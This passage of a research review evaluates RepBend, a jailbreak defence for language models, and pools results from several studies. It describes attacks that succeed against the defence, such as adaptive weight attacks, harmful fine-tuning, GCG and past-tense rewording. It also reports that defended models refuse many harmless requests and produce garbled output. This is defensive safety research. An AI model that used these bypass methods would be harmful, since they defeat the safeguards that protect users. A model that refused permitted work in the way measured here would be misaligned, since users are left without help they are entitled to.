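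These results support the original GCG figures for RepBend, but the two groups measured very different success rates against untreated Llama 3. Yousefpour and colleagues found that GCG succeeded on 37% of requests, while Wertheizer and colleagues found 5%. The groups used different requests and different judges. How much RepBend appears to help Llama 3 against GCG depends heavily on the test, but the benefit to Mistral is large in both.

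Defences that do well against standard attacks often fail against attacks designed for them, as *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) found for another defence based on activations. The same is true of RepBend, at least when the attacker can edit the weights. In *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026), researchers attacked the refusal mechanism of several defended models over eight phases, adapting the attack as they went. The attack success rate against RepBend was 4% after the first phase, in line with the low rates in the original weight orthogonalization test, but rose to 58% by the seventh. The low result for weight orthogonalization therefore seems to hold only for an attacker who stops after one try. The judge was LlamaGuard-2, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, but the rise within the test is hard to dismiss.

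### Training the harm back in

An attacker with the weights can also fine-tune the model again. Yousefpour and colleagues found that RepBend models relearn harmful behaviour when trained on unsafe data. They list this as a limitation but do not say how much data or training it takes. They note that RMU has the same weakness and regard it as an open problem for the field.

This limitation matters because part of RepBend's appeal is that the protection stays in the model when people download it. Few defences are built to survive fine-tuning, and those are imperfect. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) names only two published methods, RepNoise and TAR, that offer some resistance and have public models. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found success rates of up to 62% against TAR, using attacks that require no fine-tuning.

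### Conversations and larger models

All of these attacks use a single request. As of December 2026, there appear to be no published tests of RepBend against multi-turn jailbreaks, which build towards a harmful answer over a conversation. There also appear to be none on models with more than 14 billion parameters, or on any model released after 2024.

The closest evidence on how RepBend would handle multi-turn jailbreaks comes from tests of circuit breakers. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that 54.2% of automated multi-turn attacks succeeded against the released circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 8B. In single-turn tests by the inventors of circuit breakers, attacks on the same model succeeded 3.8% of the time on average. RepBend might do better, but it relies on the same assumption about harmful activations.

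## What does it cost in ability and helpfulness?

Yousefpour and colleagues call the loss of usability and general ability "negligible", and in their own tests it was small. Two rival groups measured much larger losses. Simko and colleagues found that the RepBend team's released Llama 3 8B model solved 49% of the school maths problems in a standard test, while the untreated model solved 75%. Park, Park and Kang (2025), in *ASGUARD*, applied RepBend to Llama 3.1 8B and found that it refused 78% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, up from 29%. That increase may be largely due to how Park and colleagues trained the model. The maths result is harder to dismiss, because Simko and colleagues tested the RepBend team's own model.

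### The original measurements

Yousefpour and colleagues measured ability with eight benchmarks. They cover conversation (MT-Bench), general knowledge (MMLU), reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard, ARC-Challenge and Winogrande), resistance to common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), school maths (GSM8K) and coding (Codex-Eval). For over-refusal they used XSTest and a set of harmless requests from WildJailbreak that look like attacks, with GPT-4 as the judge. Higher is better in every column:

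| Model or defence | Mistral ability | Mistral XSTest | Mistral WildJailbreak | Llama 3 ability | Llama 3 XSTest | Llama 3 WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 59.18 | 85.78 | 100.00 | 67.14 | 85.11 | 92.00 |
| NPO | 53.94 | 68.89 | 70.00 | 66.71 | 74.45 | 43.20 |
| RMU | 47.32 | 78.44 | 90.40 | 54.84 | 76.89 | 72.40 |
| Circuit breakers, retrained | 58.97 | 86.89 | 97.60 | 66.58 | 84.44 | 89.20 |
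| Circuit breakers, released | 58.93 | 86.22 | 82.00 | 66.47 | 85.78 | 52.40 |
| RepBend | 57.68 | 84.89 | 93.60 | 65.90 | 84.11 | 89.20 |

RepBend lowered Mistral's average ability score by 1.5 points and Llama 3's by 1.2, slightly more than circuit breakers did. Llama 3 lost 4.0 points on coding and 3.5 on BIG-Bench Hard but gained 1.8 on TruthfulQA, while Mistral lost 3.5 on maths and 3.1 on TruthfulQA.

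RepBend caused far less over-refusal than NPO, which more than halved Llama 3's compliance with the harmless WildJailbreak requests. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training, cut Llama 3's compliance to 28.4% but left Mistral's at 99.6%, above RepBend's 93.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers kept compliance slightly higher than RepBend did on both models, though it scored lower on XSTest. The WildJailbreak scores move in steps of 0.4 points, which implies 250 requests, so RepBend made Llama 3 refuse about seven more of them than before and Mistral sixteen more.

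The one-point drop on XSTest is weaker evidence about over-refusal than it seems, because the score almost certainly also gives credit for refusing unsafe prompts. A model that refused more harmless prompts could offset the loss by refusing more unsafe ones. *TERM* (2026), a paper on another jailbreak defence, describes the benchmark as having 250 harmless prompts, and it also has 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Untreated Llama 3's score of 85.11% works out at 383 of all 450 prompts. If the score counted only compliance, the model would have complied with at least 133 of the unsafe prompts, which is very unlikely for Llama 3.

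RepBend reduced compliance with harmless requests by very different amounts in the other two models. Qwen2.5 14B fell from 100% to 99.6% on harmless WildJailbreak requests and from 86.67 to 82.22 on XSTest. Gemma 2 2B fell from 98.8% to 82.8% on WildJailbreak and from 78.67 to 70.34 on XSTest. Neither model lost more than a point on MMLU, and both scored slightly higher on MT-Bench. Gemma's extra refusals could be due to its size, since it is by far the smallest of the four models, or to the loss weights, which Yousefpour and colleagues had tuned on larger models and reused.

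### What goes into the overall score

Yousefpour and colleagues combine these results with the jailbreak tests into one number:

Overall = (S + R + A) / 3

S is 100 minus the average attack success rate, R is the average of the two over-refusal scores, and A is average ability. RepBend has the highest overall score on both models, with 81.23 on Mistral and 83.14 on Llama 3. Splitting its lead into the three parts gives the following, in points:

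| RepBend compared with | Lead | From safety | From over-refusal | From ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated Mistral | 17.42 | +19.13 | −1.22 | −0.50 |
| Retrained circuit breakers, Mistral | 3.89 | +5.32 | −1.00 | −0.43 |
| Untreated Llama 3 | 9.24 | +10.29 | −0.63 | −0.41 |
| Retrained circuit breakers, Llama 3 | 1.53 | +1.81 | −0.06 | −0.23 |

In each of these comparisons, RepBend leads overall only because of its safety score, and it is slightly behind on the other two parts. Its lead over retrained circuit breakers on Llama 3 also depends on a single attack, the embedding attack, which succeeded 41.67% of the time against circuit breakers and 3.33% against RepBend. Without that test, the overall scores would be 83.19 for circuit breakers and 83.15 for RepBend.

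RepBend leads the released circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 by 7.27 points, and 5.86 of those come from over-refusal, because the released model complied with barely half of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. On Mistral, the paper prints 73.62 for released circuit breakers, but its formula gives 77.11, which doesn't change which method comes first.

An equal-weight average is a reasonable way to summarise a table, but it gives a point of attack resistance the same weight as a point of ability. A company whose customers mostly ask for help with code might give ability more weight.

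### Lost maths in the released Llama model

Simko and colleagues tested the released models on five benchmarks. Their results for Llama 3 8B are below, in percent. The "margin only" column is their version of RepBend's loss with a limit on the outward push and no term separating harmless from harmful text:

| Test | Untreated | Circuit breakers | RepBend | Margin only | Full triplet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
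| GSM8K | 75.36 | 75.44 | 49.05 | 73.84 | 74.30 |
| TruthfulQA, written answers | 46.39 | 48.23 | 2.08 | 45.29 | 45.65 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 36.23 | 36.96 | 41.00 | 40.27 | 40.76 |
| MMLU | 63.72 | 63.57 | 60.26 | 63.84 | 63.85 |
| ARC-Easy | 81.61 | 81.44 | 80.98 | 81.94 | 81.27 |
| HellaSwag | 57.75 | 57.46 | 60.58 | 59.56 | 59.62 |

RepBend's severe losses are on the two tests in which the model writes its own answer. The other four are multiple choice, where the software usually only compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed options. RepBend did better than the original model on two of the multiple-choice tests.

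Simko and colleagues print three of the RepBend model's GSM8K answers. It correctly worked out how much money a boy had left after three days at an arcade. Asked to count the insects in a garden with 50 ants and half as many bugs, it began to calculate half of 50 and then broke into repeated fragments such as "illet". Its answer to a question about a hunter's wolves and cougars ended the same way. Nothing in the garden question is alarming, though the hunting question mentions killing.

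The fragment "illet" also fills the answers to harmful requests that Yousefpour and colleagues show, including one about making hydrogen cyanide at home. This is fairly strong evidence that the defence itself causes the maths failures, and that something in the ordinary solution triggers the breakdown that training created for harmful text.

RepBend's GSM8K score is 65% of the untreated model's, and even rare breakdowns could cause a drop that large. If every correct solution were 100 tokens long, a 0.43% chance of breaking down at each token would ruin 35% of them. A long answer gives the defence many chances to stop an attacker, but also many chances to misfire on an ordinary user.

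### Possible explanations

Yousefpour and colleagues reported 73.0% on GSM8K for RepBend on Llama 3, against 74.5% for the untreated model. Their scores come in steps of half a point, which suggests that they used 200 questions. That would make their sampling error about 3 points. The full test has 1,319 problems, as *TERM* notes, and Simko and colleagues' percentages fit that number exactly, so their sampling error is about 1.4 points. The gap between 73.0% and Simko and colleagues' 49.05% is roughly seven times the combined error, so chance can't explain it.

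Yousefpour and colleagues ran Safety-Eval, a program from the Allen Institute for AI, while Simko and colleagues ran lm-eval. The untreated model scored almost the same in both, so lm-eval isn't simply a harder test. But its prompts may have lowered the RepBend model's score in particular. The sample answers copy GSM8K's notation, with four hash signs before the result, which suggests that the prompts included worked examples. Such prompts would differ from most of the chats in RepBend's training data. Running both programs on one copy of the model would show whether the software explains the difference. Even if the prompt format caused the loss, anyone who writes prompts that way would still see it.

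Another possibility is that the groups tested different copies of the model. AIM Intelligence's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *RepBend_Llama3_8B*, shows uploads about a month apart. Featherless' *RepBend Llama3 8B* (2025) lists another copy under a different account, dated 7 April 2025. Simko and colleagues say only that they used the publicly available model. Their copy's resistance to GCG was close to the published figure, so it can't be wholly different from the one in the paper, but a few more training steps might make the model worse at maths without changing the GCG result.

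The scoring also differs for TruthfulQA. Yousefpour and colleagues list two fine-tuned Llama 2 models as judges, one for truth and one for informativeness, while lm-eval usually compares the wording of each answer with lists of true and false answers. This helps explain why untreated Llama 3 scored 60.83% in one study and 46.39% in the other. It doesn't explain a fall to 2.08% (17 of 817 questions), since circuit breakers scored 48.23% under the same rules. Fluent but false answers would probably match the true list more often than that by chance, so the low score suggests that most of the answers were empty or garbled.

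Simko and colleagues attribute the losses to overfitting, meaning that training strengthened the defence so much that it damaged ordinary language. Their margin-only version, in which the outward push eventually stops, supports this. It still scored 73.84% on GSM8K after 1,100 training steps, compared with the 450 steps used in the published recipe for Llama 3. However, it also gave a weight of 0.9 instead of 0.3 to the KL term, which keeps harmless outputs close to the original model's, and that change alone might have preserved the GSM8K score.

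An unlimited push doesn't always severely damage a model. RepBend's loss has no limit on Mistral either, yet Simko and colleagues measured 42.15% on GSM8K for the released version, against 41.77% for untreated Mistral. Its score for written TruthfulQA answers fell by a modest 3.9 points. Mistral's recipe stopped after 300 steps, so the most likely explanation is that Llama 3 trained long enough for the push to damage its handling of harmless text, and the loss had no limit to prevent this. Nobody has published scores from successive stages of the training, which would test this directly.

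### Training against past-tense requests

Park and colleagues studied a simple jailbreak that puts a request in the past tense. Some models that refuse to explain how to make Molotov cocktails will answer when asked how people made them. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write 20 past-tense versions of each of 100 harmful requests from the JBB-Behaviors collection. GPT-4.1 rated the answers from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a successful attack.

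Their own defence, ASGuard, targets attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. It finds the heads involved in the attack and learns to rescale their output. The researchers fine-tune the model to refuse while the rescaling is on, then remove the rescaling. For comparison, they trained RepBend and circuit breakers on past-tense requests from JBB-Behaviors, so the training and test requests came from the same collection.

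They measured over-refusal with OR-Bench-Hard, a set of difficult harmless requests. In each cell below, the first number is the attack success rate and the second is the percentage of those harmless requests that the model refused. Lower is better for both:

| Model | Untreated | Circuit breakers | RepBend | ASGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42 / 28.9 | 0 / 84.8 | 11 / 77.9 | 8 / 66.8 |
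| Qwen2.5 7B | 51 / 12.9 | 47 / 13.1 | 30 / 12.2 | 8 / 70.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38 / 70.5 | 36 / 71.1 | 27 / 84.7 | 19 / 88.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 28 / 43.5 | 20 / 43.1 | 23 / 42.8 | 9 / 69.2 |

RepBend changed MMLU scores by no more than 0.1 points on any of the four models, so its side effects were almost entirely added refusals of harmless requests. This increase was severe on Llama 3.1. On OLMo 2, RepBend had little effect on either attack success or refusals. Its best result was on Qwen2.5, where it lowered attack success by 21 points without adding refusals. ASGuard lowered attack success on Qwen2.5 by 22 points more than RepBend did, but the model went from refusing about one in eight harmless requests to refusing seven in ten.

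Park and colleagues also devised an overall score, and ASGuard's is higher than RepBend's on all four models. However, this score can penalize over-refusal very little. On Qwen2.5, ordinary fine-tuning on refusals produced a model that refused 98.5% of the harmless requests, yet it scored 58.7, almost the same as ASGuard's 58.8.

The experiment was repeated on Llama 3.1 with two other attacks. Training RepBend against GCG cut that attack's success rate from 15% to 5% and raised refusals of harmless requests to 50.4%. ASGuard cut the success rate to 1%, with 59.5% of harmless requests refused. RepBend's worst result was against LogiBreak, which rewrites requests in formal logic. The attack's success rate fell from 30% to 13%, but refusals of harmless requests rose to 78.9% and refusals of openly toxic requests fell from 88.5% to 68.7%.

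These numbers may not fully apply to the published method, because Park and colleagues trained differently. On Llama 3.1, they used half the published learning rate and pushed harmful activations at layers 24 and up instead of 20 and up. They also chose a setting called "target". According to AIM Intelligence's *Representation Bending*, the code's documentation, this setting computes the loss on safe text only at the target layers. The published recipe computes that loss at every layer.

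The training data probably matter more. The original recipe includes harmless requests from WildGuardMix, while Park and colleagues took their safe examples from OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraChat, two collections of ordinary chat. A model trained on harmful requests and everyday conversation has little reason to learn the difference between suspicious and harmful requests, which is what OR-Bench-Hard tests. Park and colleagues say they followed the official code and recommended settings, and warn that their absolute attack success rates may differ from those in the original papers. Their experiment, which comes from the inventors of a competing method, is best read as a test of what happens when a developer uses RepBend against one narrow attack.

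### When the model writes nonsense

Yousefpour and colleagues found that Llama 3 gave garbled answers to 3 of the 320 HarmBench requests, but they give no count for Mistral. They suspect that garbling depends on the attack as well as the model, because white-box attacks push the activations further and so produce more scrambled tokens.

Nonsense is as safe as a refusal but less helpful, because with a refusal the user at least learns what happened and knows to try another wording. One of the garbled responses was to a request to slant an encyclopaedia passage about the 1919 Jallianwala Bagh massacre against the protesters. If the model had refused, it could have explained what was wrong with the request.

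The count of 3 in 320 covers only plain harmful requests, so it doesn't measure how often harmless ones fail. The two kinds of failure don't seem to go together either, since Mistral garbled more harmful answers but Llama 3 lost maths ability. Simko and colleagues acknowledge that their method and others like it could produce incoherent text when a model misclassifies a harmless input as harmful. They recommend extra safeguards before anyone uses such models in critical settings.

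### The price of tuning

A single RepBend training run is short, but finding good settings takes a lot of compute. The main search took 960 GPU-hours. Yousefpour and colleagues used about 500 more on early exploration and 640 on further experiments during peer review, for a total of about 2,100. Simko and colleagues report about 2,000 GPU-hours for all their training and experiments, so this is an ordinary amount for a research project, though still a lot for a small team that wants to protect one model.

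Reusing published settings saves most of that money but risks side effects such as Gemma 2 2B's extra refusals. A developer who runs a search also has to choose the right tests. The released Llama model lost 3.5 points on MMLU but a third of its maths score, so a developer who checked only multiple-choice scores would have had little warning of the larger loss.
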